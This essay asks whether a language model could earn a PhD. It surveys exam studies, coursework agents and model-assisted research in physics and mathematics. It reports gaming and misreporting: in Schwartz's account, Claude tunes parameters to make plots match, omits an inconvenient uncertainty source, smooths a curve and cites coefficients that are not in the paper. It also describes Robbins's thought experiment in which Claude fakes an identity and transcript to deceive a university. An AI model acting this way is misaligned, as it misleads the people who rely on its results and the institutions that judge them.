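# Could a Language Model Earn a PhD or Run for Office, and What Would That Show?

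## What is a human-scale task, and what does earning a PhD involve?

Some tasks, such as earning a PhD or running for office, take a person months or years and require many different skills. A PhD student has to get into a university, take courses, pass exams, find a question that nobody has answered, spend years answering it, write up the result and defend it in front of experts. A candidate for office has to get onto the ballot, raise money, settle on positions, talk to many strangers and respond to unexpected events, and then the voters decide. Could an AI system complete either task, and how much would its success or failure show about its general capability, meaning its ability to handle many kinds of tasks, including unfamiliar ones?

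Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text, and then train further, to produce text, code and actions. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. On its own, a model only takes in text (and often images) and produces more text. It cannot look anything up or send an email. Developers make such actions possible by running the model in a loop. A program supplies a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a command line. The model's output names a tool and an action, the program carries out the action, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. The loop repeats until the work is finished or the budget runs out. A model running in such a loop is an agent, and the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions is its scaffold.

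The scaffold matters a good deal for long tasks. A model can take in only so much text at once, and the record of a months-long project will exceed that limit, so the scaffold has to store notes and retrieve the relevant ones when they are needed. Two agents built on the same model can therefore perform quite differently on the same project.

### Four features of a human-scale task

Here, a human-scale task means one that takes a person months or years, requires many skills, and comes without complete instructions. People or institutions judge its outcome. "Make an original contribution to knowledge" and "get elected" are both loose instructions, though an election has a clear end.

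A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a set scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, has become one. Each problem takes minutes, tests one kind of skill and comes with a full statement of what to find. The answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it instantly. Benchmarks like this are cheap to run and easy to repeat, and researchers can test two models on equal terms. A doctorate has none of these features, so anyone who wants to test an agent on a task of that size has to run what researchers call an open-world evaluation, in which the agent attempts one long, loosely specified task in the real world and people study the record of what it did.

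A task can have some of the four features without the others. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen takes minutes, but it is loose and mixes several skills. A programming job can take a week and still come with automatic tests that settle whether the code works. Institutions can also turn a candidate away for reasons unrelated to the work, such as university rules on who can register as a student or election laws on who can stand. So a stage of a human-scale task may test whether the candidate can do the work (ability), keep at it for years (persistence) or take part at all under the rules (legal standing). Institutions rarely need to separate these, since they designed their tests for people. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, points out that the designers of such tests assume the test taker shares the basic features of human intelligence.

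### Proposals to test a machine on a whole undertaking

The idea is older than language models. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner, and a machine passes if the judge cannot tell it from a person. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, suggested replacing it with an "employment test". AI programs pass if they can perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and the fraction of jobs they can do measures progress, according to a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. Nilsson's lecture slides, which set the two tests side by side, list housekeeping cleaners as well as desk workers such as receptionists, financial examiners and computer programmers.

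According to *What is AGI?* (2013), Nilsson also softened the requirement so that the capability to automate a job was enough, whether or not anyone actually automated it. He did so partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as the making of buggy whips did. MIRI, the AI safety research institute that published the piece, suggested testing for this capability by listing economically important jobs and giving the machine the vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. It admitted that this was a bit unfair, since probably no single human could pass them all.

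The closest precursor to the PhD question is the "robot college student test" proposed by Ben Goertzel, who researches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the broad range of abilities that people have. In the 2012 wording that MIRI quotes, a robot has to enrol in a human university, take classes "in the same way as humans" and get its degree. The university's usual teachers and examiners judge its work. The emphasis on classes suggests a taught degree, and the quoted wording doesn't mention original research. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, described graduation from a university as a relatively straightforward way to recognise human-level AGI once it exists. He thought partial progress was much harder to measure. This is a drawback, because the test provides no way to assess what a robot has shown if it drops out in its second year.

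Goertzel was also one of twelve researchers who had tried to fill that gap. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, took Nilsson's goal as the end point and laid out milestones on the way to it, following the development of a child. Each milestone had its own manner of judging:

- In the video-game scenario, a system has to learn a wide range of games, including ones its developers have never seen, and the game scores measure its success.
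- In a real or virtual preschool, a robot or virtual agent faces variants of the tasks that psychologists use to measure the intelligence of young children.
- In the reading scenario, the system works through the grade-school reading curriculum and sits the usual assessments. A related scenario has it turn a story into, say, a film sequence, or describe a film in words.
- In the high-school scenario, the system joins a real class as an avatar on a big screen. Its academic progress counts, and so do its way of going about problems and its classmates' opinions of it in surveys. The effect of its presence on how much the other students learn could count too.
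- In the coffee test, a robot knocks on the door of an ordinary house, explains itself, finds the kitchen and makes coffee to the householder's taste. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

The coffee test comes from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that any robot would ever manage it. A ten-year-old can do it with a little practice, and it takes far less time than a doctorate. But it is open-ended like a doctorate, because, as Adams and colleagues put it, "the robot has to find the problems as well as to solve them". In the classroom scenario, hidden staff may see and hear for the machine, so that researchers can study its higher abilities without waiting for better perception. Anyone testing an agent on a long task must also decide how much human help to allow.

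Adams and colleagues also saw that a developer might get round a long list of tasks by writing a narrow program for each one and bundling them all behind a simple selector. To prevent this, they proposed defining the tasks fairly broadly and drawing the setting from a wide class, such as any preschool or any textbook, instead of using one the developers know in advance.

By 2023 language models could hold a convincing conversation, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, thought the Turing test had more or less been passed. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It would research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A human could still approve some steps, open the bank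 account and sign the papers. The test needs no examiner because customers decide the outcome and the account balance records it. Suleyman was more interested in what a machine could achieve in the world than in whether it was intelligent. He expected that an AI able to pass would also be able to help win elections.

The most recent proposal is the "Turing-AGI test", which Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). The test subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the subject, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The judge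 keeps the task secret until the test begins, because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any public test set. The 2012 roadmap describes a similar worry, and letting a human judge choose the task freely addresses it fairly directly. However, two judges may set work of very different difficulty.

Researchers disagree about what passing any of these tests would prove. The tests differ most in length and in who judges them. Ng's lasts days, Suleyman's lasts months and a degree lasts years. A business can succeed by any lawful means that customers will pay for, but a university also judges how the student did the work. Unlike Goertzel's all-or-nothing test, a doctorate has a series of stages, each with its own judges, so an agent that fails one has still passed the earlier ones.

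### The official standard

British universities award doctorates in their own name, but they have to align their criteria with a national standard. QAA's *The Frameworks for Higher Education Qualifications of UK Degree-Awarding Bodies* (2024) contains it; QAA is the Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education. A person who receives a doctorate must have demonstrated four things:

- the creation and interpretation of new knowledge, through original research or other advanced scholarship, at a quality that would satisfy peer reviewers and merit publication
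- a systematic understanding of a substantial body of knowledge at the forefront of a discipline or area of professional practice
- the general ability to conceive, design and carry out a research project, and "to adjust the project design in the light of unforeseen problems"
- a detailed understanding of the techniques of research in the field

A master's student only has to show originality in applying knowledge, while a doctoral student has to produce new knowledge. The third requirement least resembles an examination, because it concerns what the student does when the plan stops working.

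Universities award qualifications for demonstrated outcomes, not years served, so finishing the work in a month would not in itself disqualify an agent. QAA also does not let universities use marking schemes in which strength on one required outcome makes up for the absence of another. This matters for language models because they can excel at one task and fail at another that people find similar or easier. Read literally, the standard would exclude a model that produced a publishable theorem but could not rescue a failing project.

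### How long it takes, and how many finish

QAA puts the normal workload of a doctorate at three full-time calendar years. American doctorates take longer. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, reports in *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* that the median times for 2024 graduates were 5.7 years from starting the doctoral programme, 7.3 years from starting graduate school and 8.6 years from earning a bachelor's degree. The last figure was 10.8 years in 1994. Graduates in science and engineering are slightly quicker, at 5.6 years from the start of the programme. They earned 79% of American doctorates in 2024, up from 66% in 2004, according to NCSES. Many of those fields involve work in laboratories or outdoors, which an agent that acts only through a computer cannot do by itself.

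The dropout rate is harder to find. The NCSES survey is a census of people who have received a research doctorate, 58,131 of them in the academic year 2024. It leaves out students who quit, so it yields no dropout rate, and the median of 5.7 years describes only those who finished. In the UK, QAA's *Characteristics Statement* (2020) on the doctorate notes that only a minority of candidates fail the final assessment outright, but candidates reach that assessment only after getting through several years of reviews. Neither source gives the chance that a newly admitted student will finish. A fair comparison with an agent would need that number, because if many capable people start a doctorate and leave, one failed attempt by one agent is fairly weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

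### The stages of a doctorate

The first step in earning a PhD is admission, and each university sets its own entry requirements. QAA reports that new doctoral candidates increasingly have a master's degree already, though in some subjects a bachelor's degree is usual, and some people enter on the basis of professional experience. Admissions staff use these records as evidence of ability, but admission also gives the applicant the legal status of a registered student. It therefore depends on both ability and eligibility for that status, and an agent could have excellent ability but no way to become eligible.

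One British route, the doctorate by retrospective publication, partly bypasses this stage. The candidate submits published papers or books with a substantial commentary that connects them, then defends them orally. Some universities do not require formal registration or a programme of study for it. They award it infrequently, and eligibility rules differ, but it shows that a candidate can earn the degree through published work and a defence without years of enrolment.

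Courses mainly test ability, and they are the part of a PhD closest to what benchmarks already measure. American students typically spend their first years on them. The British PhD grew out of an apprenticeship to a senior scholar and traditionally had little formal teaching, although "integrated" doctorates now include taught modules in the first year or two. QAA describes the results of these modules as gateways to the next stage, and they do not necessarily count towards the final decision.

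In American PhD programs, a student must pass a qualifying examination, a written or oral test usually taken after the courses, to become a candidate for the degree. The closest British equivalent is the first formal progress review, which takes place after six months at some universities but more often at the end of the first year. A neutral assessor or panel normally takes part, and a good result confirms the student as a doctoral candidate. Both the examination and the review test ability, but British reviews also test persistence because students must keep showing progress at later reviews, which are often annual.

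A PhD has no separate exam for choosing a research question, and this may be the stage that exam results predict worst. Exams provide the questions, but a doctoral student has to find one that is open, worth answering and small enough to finish, which takes an ability closer to judgement than to knowledge. Supervisors usually help with this, and in the Engineering Doctorate an industrial partner sets the topic. This help complicates comparisons between students and AI agents, because an agent without a supervisor is attempting something harder than most students do, while an agent with a good supervisor may owe the best idea in its thesis to a person.

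The research itself takes up most of the remaining time and tests both ability and persistence. A student has to stay motivated through failed experiments, often on little money. An agent does not get discouraged in the way a student does, or need to pay rent, but it must keep working toward a goal over a very long run of actions. It must also notice when an early result was wrong and go back. Its only memory for doing this is whatever notes the scaffold has kept.

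The dissertation presents the research so that others can examine it. Its length varies widely. QAA mentions theses of up to 100,000 words in the more discursive subjects, while a mathematician with an elegant solution to an old problem may need only a short one. Most examiners look for original work that contributes to the subject and is good enough to publish, and parts of a thesis can meet that standard even if the whole does not. Writing a thesis tests ability, and a book-length one also takes some persistence. Length alone does not earn a PhD, though a language model can produce long text very easily.

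The last step is the oral defence, which British universities call the viva. At least two examiners read the thesis, at least one of them from outside the university, and each normally writes an independent report before they meet the candidate. The examination is private in Britain, but in some other European countries it is public and the outcome is usually known beforehand. British examiners do not normally give their verdict before the viva because, as QAA explains, one of its purposes is to check that the candidate wrote the thesis and did the research it describes. The defence therefore tests ability, through live answers to unexpected questions, and also a kind of standing, namely whether the candidate is the author.

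Candidates who pass often still have to make corrections. Three to six months for minor corrections and six to twelve for major ones are not uncommon. The degree carries no grade. The examiners make a recommendation to the university, and a senior committee makes the final decision on its behalf.

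## Can models pass the courses and examinations of a degree?

Examinations are the easiest stage of a degree to try on a machine, because they come with questions, answers and a pass mark. In 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT, Japan's National Institute of Informatics began work on a system to take the country's university entrance examination. The project ran until 2016, and the system was known as the Todai robot, after the short Japanese name for the University of Tokyo. Chang reported in *Robots can now get into college, surpassing human scores on standardized tests* that the system scored 511 points out of 950 in the first year it beat the national average of 416. It did especially well in mathematics and history. The score gave it an 80% chance of getting into one of 441 private and 33 national universities, a level its developers had not expected to reach until 2021.

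Universities use entrance examinations because a person who passes one can usually cope with the courses that follow. Nobody could assume this about the Todai robot, so later researchers have given language models actual course material.

### Whole courses

*Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tested two models on 5,579 questions from the past exams, assignments and exercise sessions of 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The courses belonged to nine programmes, from first-year engineering to a master's in data science, and made up between a third and two thirds of each programme's required courses. The models were GPT-3.5, which was free at the time, and GPT-4, then widely considered the strongest public model. The researchers asked each question in eight ways, from simply pasting it in to telling the model to criticise and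 revise its first answer, and counted the most common answer as the model's.

On this measure, GPT-4 got 65.8% of the questions right and GPT-3.5 got 52.2%. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4 would have passed at least 80% of the tested courses in every programme, and all of them in the physics bachelor's and the computer science master's. At 70%, it would have passed only 27% to 57%, depending on the programme. Borges and colleagues also report that at least one of the eight answers was right for 85.1% of the questions. A user who can recognise a correct answer could get close to that figure, but would be supplying part of the ability.

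These pass rates cover only some of what the courses require. The question set leaves out about 57% of the material the researchers first collected, and it has no questions with diagrams or graphs. They also excluded labs and projects, because those have no single correct answer to mark against. GPT-4 marked the open-ended answers. Teaching staff checked its marking on 933 questions, and their average grade differed from GPT-4's by only 2.75%, but by 26% in one course. GPT-4 was weakest at mathematical derivations, including some that students handled fairly well.

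Projects are the part of a taught course most like research, so leaving them out matters for the PhD question. Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025) included them in *The Lazy Student's Dream*. They gave ChatGPT all of the roughly 115 pieces of work in the University of Illinois's autumn 2024 undergraduate course on aerospace control systems. These were homework, two midterm examinations, a final examination and three programming projects with written reports. They used the free version of ChatGPT, which they identify as GPT-4, and handed in its answers almost unedited.

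| Part of the course | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Examinations | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Whole course | 82.24% | 84.99% |

Both totals earn a B. ChatGPT scored higher than the class in the examinations but almost 17 points lower in the projects. Its project code had the basic functions but tended to fail at combining parts into a working system and at handling errors. Its reports described methods well but justified design choices less well, and some of their precise figures were made up.

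The 82.24% in this study took somewhat more work than the title suggests, because it comes from the most laborious of three ways of asking, in which the user first found and pasted in the lecture notes on the topic. On homework, the model could also try again after the course software marked an answer wrong. The examinations suited it too, because the automatically marked part of the final repeated homework questions in new variants. ChatGPT scored 97.4% on that part.

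Results also vary by course. In *A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems* (2024), ChatGPT passed one civil engineering course but scored below the class average. It failed both examinations in another course, which the average student would likely have passed with a C. One instructor there thought an answer looked like the work of a student "following an old example problem" without thinking about the question asked.

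### Examiners who did not know

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) put AI-written answers through the University of Reading's normal examination process in the summer of 2023. The university set up accounts for 33 invented students, and the researchers used them to submit 63 scripts written by GPT-4 to five psychology modules across all three years of a bachelor's degree. The markers did not know about the study.

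Students took these examinations at home, with access to books and the internet. They wrote either four short answers in two and a half hours or one 1,500-word essay within eight hours. The researchers used a standard prompt for each format and hardly edited the output. Markers flagged only four of the 63 AI-written scripts for poor practice or misconduct, and mentioned AI in two of those cases. The other 59 scored, on average, slightly more than half a degree class (a little over five percentage points) higher than the real students' scripts.

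The final-year module was an exception, with GPT-4's grades towards the bottom of the students' range. GPT-4 may cope worse as the material gets more abstract, but the module had only three AI scripts, so the result could easily be chance. Some of the real students had also probably used ChatGPT, and the researchers could not tell how many. The study does establish fairly firmly that GPT-4 could earn good marks for short written work in unsupervised examinations, from examiners who believed they were marking a student.

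### Newer models and online courses

In August 2026, a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) concluded that AI can complete almost all of the university's undergraduate written assignments (Spitalniak, 2026, *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*). The committee wanted faculty to be able to change their courses without year-long reviews. *MIT Warns That AI Can Now Credibly Complete Pretty Much Any Undergrad* (Landymore, 2026) says the models complete the work "credibly", which presumably means that it would pass as a student's, a lower bar than earning top marks.

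Some teachers have already redesigned their courses in response to language models. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes an introductory AI course at the University of Washington Bothell in which language models can complete most of the assignments. The course policy did not mention AI in 2023. By 2026 it required students to use AI, and they had to build a language model from scratch to understand the tool.

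In the studies of GPT-4, a person had to copy each question into the model and hand in the answer. An agent can log in to the course and do both. Anna Mills, who teaches English at the College of Marin in California, tried this with Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. She gave it a free account on Canvas, the software many universities use to run their courses. Mills reports in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* that it started on the quizzes right away.

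An agent called Einstein, which appeared in February 2026, was built to do students' coursework. Its developers claimed on its website that it would attend lectures, write papers, take tests and join class discussions on Canvas, according to 404 Media's *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* A journalist then tried it on a free introductory statistics course. Einstein finished all eight modules and seven quizzes in under an hour with a perfect score, while the journalist hardly looked at the course website. The score partly reflects the course's generous rules, because Einstein took one of the quizzes 15 times and a student in a normal examination gets one attempt.

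The UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) quotes a general statement by Inside Higher Ed that agents can now complete entire online courses. According to the Chinese news portal Sina's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), the New York Times reported in August 2026 that some American students hand over whole online courses to agents.

### From one online course to a degree

Hollis Robbins, a humanities scholar, has worked out how an agent might string such courses together into a bachelor's degree. Her account is a thought experiment with Anthropic's model Claude as the student, and it goes roughly like this:

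1. Claude invents a person with a plausible background and a school transcript, and adds its own test scores. It applies to a public university that asks for no essay, and somehow gets past the fact that it has no legal identity.
2. It signs up for general education courses that run online with no live classes. It reads the material, posts comments on the discussion board, submits the assignments and takes the examinations.
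3. After 28 to 40 credits it has to choose a major, which usually requires an adviser's approval. It persuades the adviser to deal with it by email, and picks a subject such as mathematics or computer science. It avoids nursing, dance and anything with a laboratory.
4. At eight courses a semester it reaches the usual 120 credits in two to three years. The registrar checks the list of courses, and the trustees confer the degree.

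Steps 2 and 4 seem quite realistic after Einstein. The hardest parts are those where a person looks at the student. Robbins admits that selective universities assess character and life experience, that many degrees end in a project which a committee has to approve, and that some departments would need to waive participation or accept simulated lab work. Her plan also has Claude take supervised examinations, but she doesn't explain how it would get past the supervisor. The plan depends on deception throughout, so it would show little about whether a university would knowingly give a machine a degree.

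Robbins argues that the degree would certify what Claude already knew, along with its skill at pretending to be human. A first-year student usually arrives without knowing the material, so a good mark is evidence that the student can learn. A model has probably met most of the content of a standard course in training, so its mark is evidence of knowledge instead. Research depends much more on learning things along the way, so a model's course marks are a weaker guide than a student's to performance in the rest of a PhD.

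### Doctoral examinations and the ceiling

Early versions of ChatGPT did worse on more advanced questions. In *Empirical assessment of ChatGPT’s answering capabilities in natural science and engineering*, participants rated its answers between partly and mostly correct, and rated them higher on bachelor's-level questions than on master's or PhD-level ones.

More recent models have closed much of that gap, at least on multiple-choice questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) tested four models in October 2025 on 433 four-option questions from Iran's 2024 and 2025 national entrance exams for doctorates in electrical and computer engineering. Each model took the questions once in Persian and once in English. Guessing would get about 25% right. GPT-5 got 79.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.4%, a difference too small to be statistically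 meaningful, while Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored between 71% and 72%.

Nearly all of the difference between the models' scores came from questions with a figure, such as a circuit diagram. On those, GPT-5 scored 73.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.5%. On questions without a figure, all four models scored between 82% and 84%. GPT-5 had a higher total mostly because it was better at reading diagrams, not because it knew more engineering.

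It is hard to say whether these scores would have won a place on a doctoral programme, because Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad had no scores from human applicants. They ran the models through a service without switching off its web search, and the questions and answers were already public, so they treat the scores as upper bounds on what the models could do without looking anything up. Each model got between 14% and 20% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other. With a single run in each language, it isn't clear how much of this comes from the language and how much is random variation.

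The same data show why high scores stop being useful for comparing models. Four models answered each question in both languages, giving eight answers per question. All eight were right on 209 questions and wrong on 28, so only the other 196 questions can help rank the models. As models improve, the number of questions they all get right grows, and the ranking depends on fewer questions.

Near the top of the scale, mistakes in the test also start to matter. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad excluded 7 of 440 questions (1.6%) from official, high-stakes examinations because the wording or figure was ambiguous. If a benchmark has a similar share of bad questions and a model scores 98%, those questions could account for most of its remaining errors, and a one-point lead for another model would mean very little.

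The usual remedy is a harder test. GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Humanity's Last Exam covers a much wider range of academic subjects, and FrontierMath contains very difficult mathematics problems. Harder questions separate the models again until the models catch up. A near-perfect score on such a test is still good evidence that a model can answer hard questions in those fields, but it can't show which of two such models is better, or what either would do with a question that nobody has prepared for it.

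### What "PhD-level" means

People describe models as "PhD-level" partly because of their scores on graduate-level questions. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that using it felt "like talking to an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert". In *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025) tried to make this description testable. He set aside factual knowledge, since anyone can look facts up, and proposed testing the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Many PhD programmes already do this by giving students a list of papers in advance and asking about them in an oral examination.

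Fortnow gave GPT-5 a version of that examination on two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest routes through a network. One paper shows that the algorithm is optimal and the other shows that it is not, so a student has to explain how both can be right. For the last question, about new directions for research, he switched to the more powerful GPT-5 Pro. He found the answers a bit more technical than he would have liked, but thought that the model would likely have passed. He added that a good PhD student might work harder to understand a paper intuitively in order to extend it later.

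This was an informal test with two papers and one examiner, who knew he was questioning a machine. Readers raised some good objections in the comments under the post. One pointed out that the newer paper cites the older one, which should make the apparent conflict easier to handle. Another noted that oral examinations work well for people because people can't remember a lot of material without understanding it. If a model can, the same answers are weaker evidence of understanding. A third wanted a stricter definition, under which a system is PhD-level if someone can direct it to write a thesis. The system would have to take a known theorem, ask the clarifying questions a bright student might ask, and write a paper that generalises the theorem.

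Fortnow did not think passing the oral was enough for a doctorate, because he could not get any language model to make real progress on an open research question. He was describing the models of September 2025, and that part of his assessment no longer holds.

The biologist Claus Wilke thinks the label "PhD-level" is misguided. In a passage quoted by the data visualisation site FlowingData, he says that a PhD takes tenacity but not exceptional intelligence. Models presumably have tenacity for as long as somebody pays for the computing, but he thinks they can't actually reason, reflect on their own thinking, build an accurate picture of a research topic and correct it over time, or deal with facts that few people have met or written about. If he is right that a PhD doesn't take exceptional intelligence, the label is a poor way to describe how intelligent a model is. FlowingData adds that most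 users wouldn't want a PhD-level assistant. They want a diligent intern who answers at once, whereas a doctoral student asks more questions and takes five to seven years to reach an uncertain answer.

Parts of Wilke's list are hard to test because people disagree about what counts as actual reasoning. His point about unfamiliar facts is easier to check, but not in an ordinary examination, because the examiner normally has to know the answer before marking it.

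## Have models produced results worth a doctorate?

A doctoral student has to answer a question that no examiner can answer yet. The degree rewards both the result and the work of reaching it. The result is easier to judge, because a reader can assess whether a theorem is good enough for a thesis no matter who chose the problem. In the best-documented cases, people chose the question and a model did most of the technical work. It is harder to tell whether an agent can run the whole project alone.

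### A physicist supervises Claude

In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a textbook on quantum field theory, supervised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 roughly as he would a second-year doctoral student. Anthropic published his account, *Vibe physics*, in March 2026.

The problem concerns the debris from high-energy collisions between electrons and positrons. Physicists describe the shape of the debris with a single number, the C-parameter, and have measured very precisely how often each value occurs. The theory of the strong nuclear force should predict those frequencies, but nobody can do the calculation exactly, so physicists add up a series of corrections, each normally smaller than the last. Near C = 3/4, a spot called the Sudakov shoulder, this method fails and the sum produces a spike that isn't real. Physicists fix this by finding the pattern in the largest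 corrections and adding them all up at once, which is called resummation.

Schwartz chose this problem because he was confident he could solve it himself. He and two colleagues had already developed the method for related quantities. In his department, first-year theory students mostly take classes. Second-year students get a well-defined project that is almost certain to succeed, often a follow-up to earlier work, and they choose their own direction later. He reasoned that models could already do the coursework, and that a model that failed at a second-year project would certainly fail at the later, more open ones.

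He first asked all the frontier models for the whole paper in one prompt, and they "failed pitifully". He then coached Claude under rules that let him only type instructions. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in work by GPT or Gemini. The three models drew up a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote a summary file after each task and read the earlier summaries before going on. After three days it had a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references.

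The draft looked professional, but Schwartz found serious problems when he read it closely:

- Claude had adjusted parameters to make its plots match, instead of finding the mistakes that made them disagree.
- In a plot with an uncertainty band, it had left out one of the three sources of uncertainty because the effect looked too large. It then smoothed the curve to make it look nicer.
- When he asked it to verify formulas, it produced documents with coefficients that were nowhere in the paper.
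- The central formula, which splits the calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately, was wrong. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it, and everything after it depended on it.

Schwartz missed the last error himself at first, and needed hours to confirm it. Claude fixed it after one short instruction to derive one component again from first principles. Schwartz also had to tell Claude which standard cross-checks to run, but Claude then finished each one in about five minutes, while a student who had to learn the check might need two weeks. He had GPT and Gemini go over Claude's calculations too, and in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

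The work took two weeks and 110 drafts. It also took 270 sessions, about 36 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 50 to 60 hours of Schwartz's own time, according to figures Anthropic published with the essay. He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year student. At forty hours a week, three to five months is roughly 500 to 900 hours, which fits his claim that Claude made him about ten times faster. But his estimate of the time needed without Claude is a guess, and nobody ran the project that way to check it.

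The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), gives a smooth prediction where the old method gave a spike. Schwartz considers it a valuable contribution, partly because its central formula expresses a new factorisation theorem, and these are rare. He put language models at the level of a first-year graduate student in August 2025 and a second-year student that December. He expected them, by "blunt extrapolation", to reach the level of a finished PhD or a postdoc around March 2027. He thinks they have plenty of creativity but lack taste, by which he means a sense of which ideas are likely to be fruitful.

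Other physicists and engineers mostly accepted the result and argued about what to credit for it. Karthik Duraisamy, in *The final few feet*, says that physicist colleagues confirmed the paper was a real contribution. He thinks Claude got close to the answer, but that the last stretch took hours of expert checking that no scaffold could yet replace. Douglas Natelson (2026), in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, notes that Schwartz is "not exactly unbiased", since he ends an essay on Anthropic's website by recommending a subscription. Natelson adds that the tools do best in well-explored areas, and that a colleague found them far less effective on much less explored problems. A reader of his blog asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before he found one that worked, which is a reasonable question about any single success.

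The paper is therefore decent evidence that a model can do the calculations for publishable physics. But Schwartz chose the problem and caught the error that would have ruined the paper, so it is weak evidence that the model could have earned the credit a student would get.

### A thesis chapter in two hours

Mathematics allows a clearer comparison, because a reader can check a proof without trusting its author. In spring 2026, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on some open questions about adding whole numbers. He describes the outcome as PhD-level research in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026).

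If you add every pair of numbers in a set of k whole numbers, including each number to itself, the number of different sums depends on the set: {0, 1, 2} gives five and {0, 1, 3} gives six. The mathematician Mel Nathanson had asked how large the numbers must be for a set to give a particular number of different sums. His own construction used numbers up to 2^k − 1, which is about a million for a set of twenty. ChatGPT took 17 minutes to find a construction in which the largest number grows only in proportion to k², the slowest growth possible.

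Gowers then asked about sums of h numbers instead of two, which is much harder. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had a construction for this case, but its numbers grew exponentially with k. It used sequences such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which some sums coincide predictably (for example, 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0). ChatGPT replaced these sequences with pairs of numbers u and 4u, and chose the values of u so that hardly any other sums coincide. The new sets keep the useful coincidences, and their numbers grow only as a fixed power of k.

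Rajagopal checked the argument and judged it almost certainly correct. He said ChatGPT's first, smaller improvement was routine, but he called the idea behind the second "original and clever" and said he would have been proud to find it after a week or two of thought. The answer is still far from exact. By his calculation, the numbers need to be no larger than about k^(10h³), which is k^270 for h = 3, while the best known lower limit is about k³.

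Gowers judged the result to be "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". ChatGPT produced it in under two hours, including the write-up. Gowers didn't think it amazing, because it relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas, but a student would have needed a good deal of time just to absorb Rajagopal's paper. Gowers says his own mathematical input was zero. Rajagopal had built the framework and had asked, through Gowers, whether smaller sets with the right properties existed, which is about as much input as a helpful supervisor might give a student.

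Gowers also gave a reason not to extend the comparison to all of mathematics. In combinatorics, mathematicians usually start with a question and work back from it. In other areas they may start with a set of ideas and see where they lead, which requires telling interesting observations from dull ones. Gowers wasn't sure how well models would do that, and he expected his assessment to be out of date within months.

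### Results beyond an ordinary thesis

In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared working with GPT-5 to working with "a grad student or colleague", but said that the model "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By August 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved or made major progress on ten long-standing problems, which the company reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026).

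One of the ten allows an unusually direct comparison with a real doctorate. It concerns games in which two players answer a referee's questions without talking to each other. If they can't win one game for certain, their chance of winning every game should shrink as more are played at once, and the problem is to show how fast. This is harder when the players share entangled quantum particles. Henry Yuen spent a couple of years on the quantum version in graduate school, and in 2016 he proved that the chance falls at least polynomially, which is fairly slow. OpenAI's model proved that it falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) says that the proof starts where his paper left off and overcomes the limits of his strategy. A month earlier he had tried GPT 5.5 on the same problem, and it had made little progress.

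On 6 October OpenAI released far more, 722 papers on 372 open problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002 while he was a doctoral student. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many variables and rules, where each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some solution satisfies every rule, a computer can find it easily. Khot conjectured that once a few rules have to fail, even telling a puzzle where 99% of the rules can hold from one where only 1% can is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. If so, the standard approximation methods for many practical optimisation problems are already about as good as fast methods can get.

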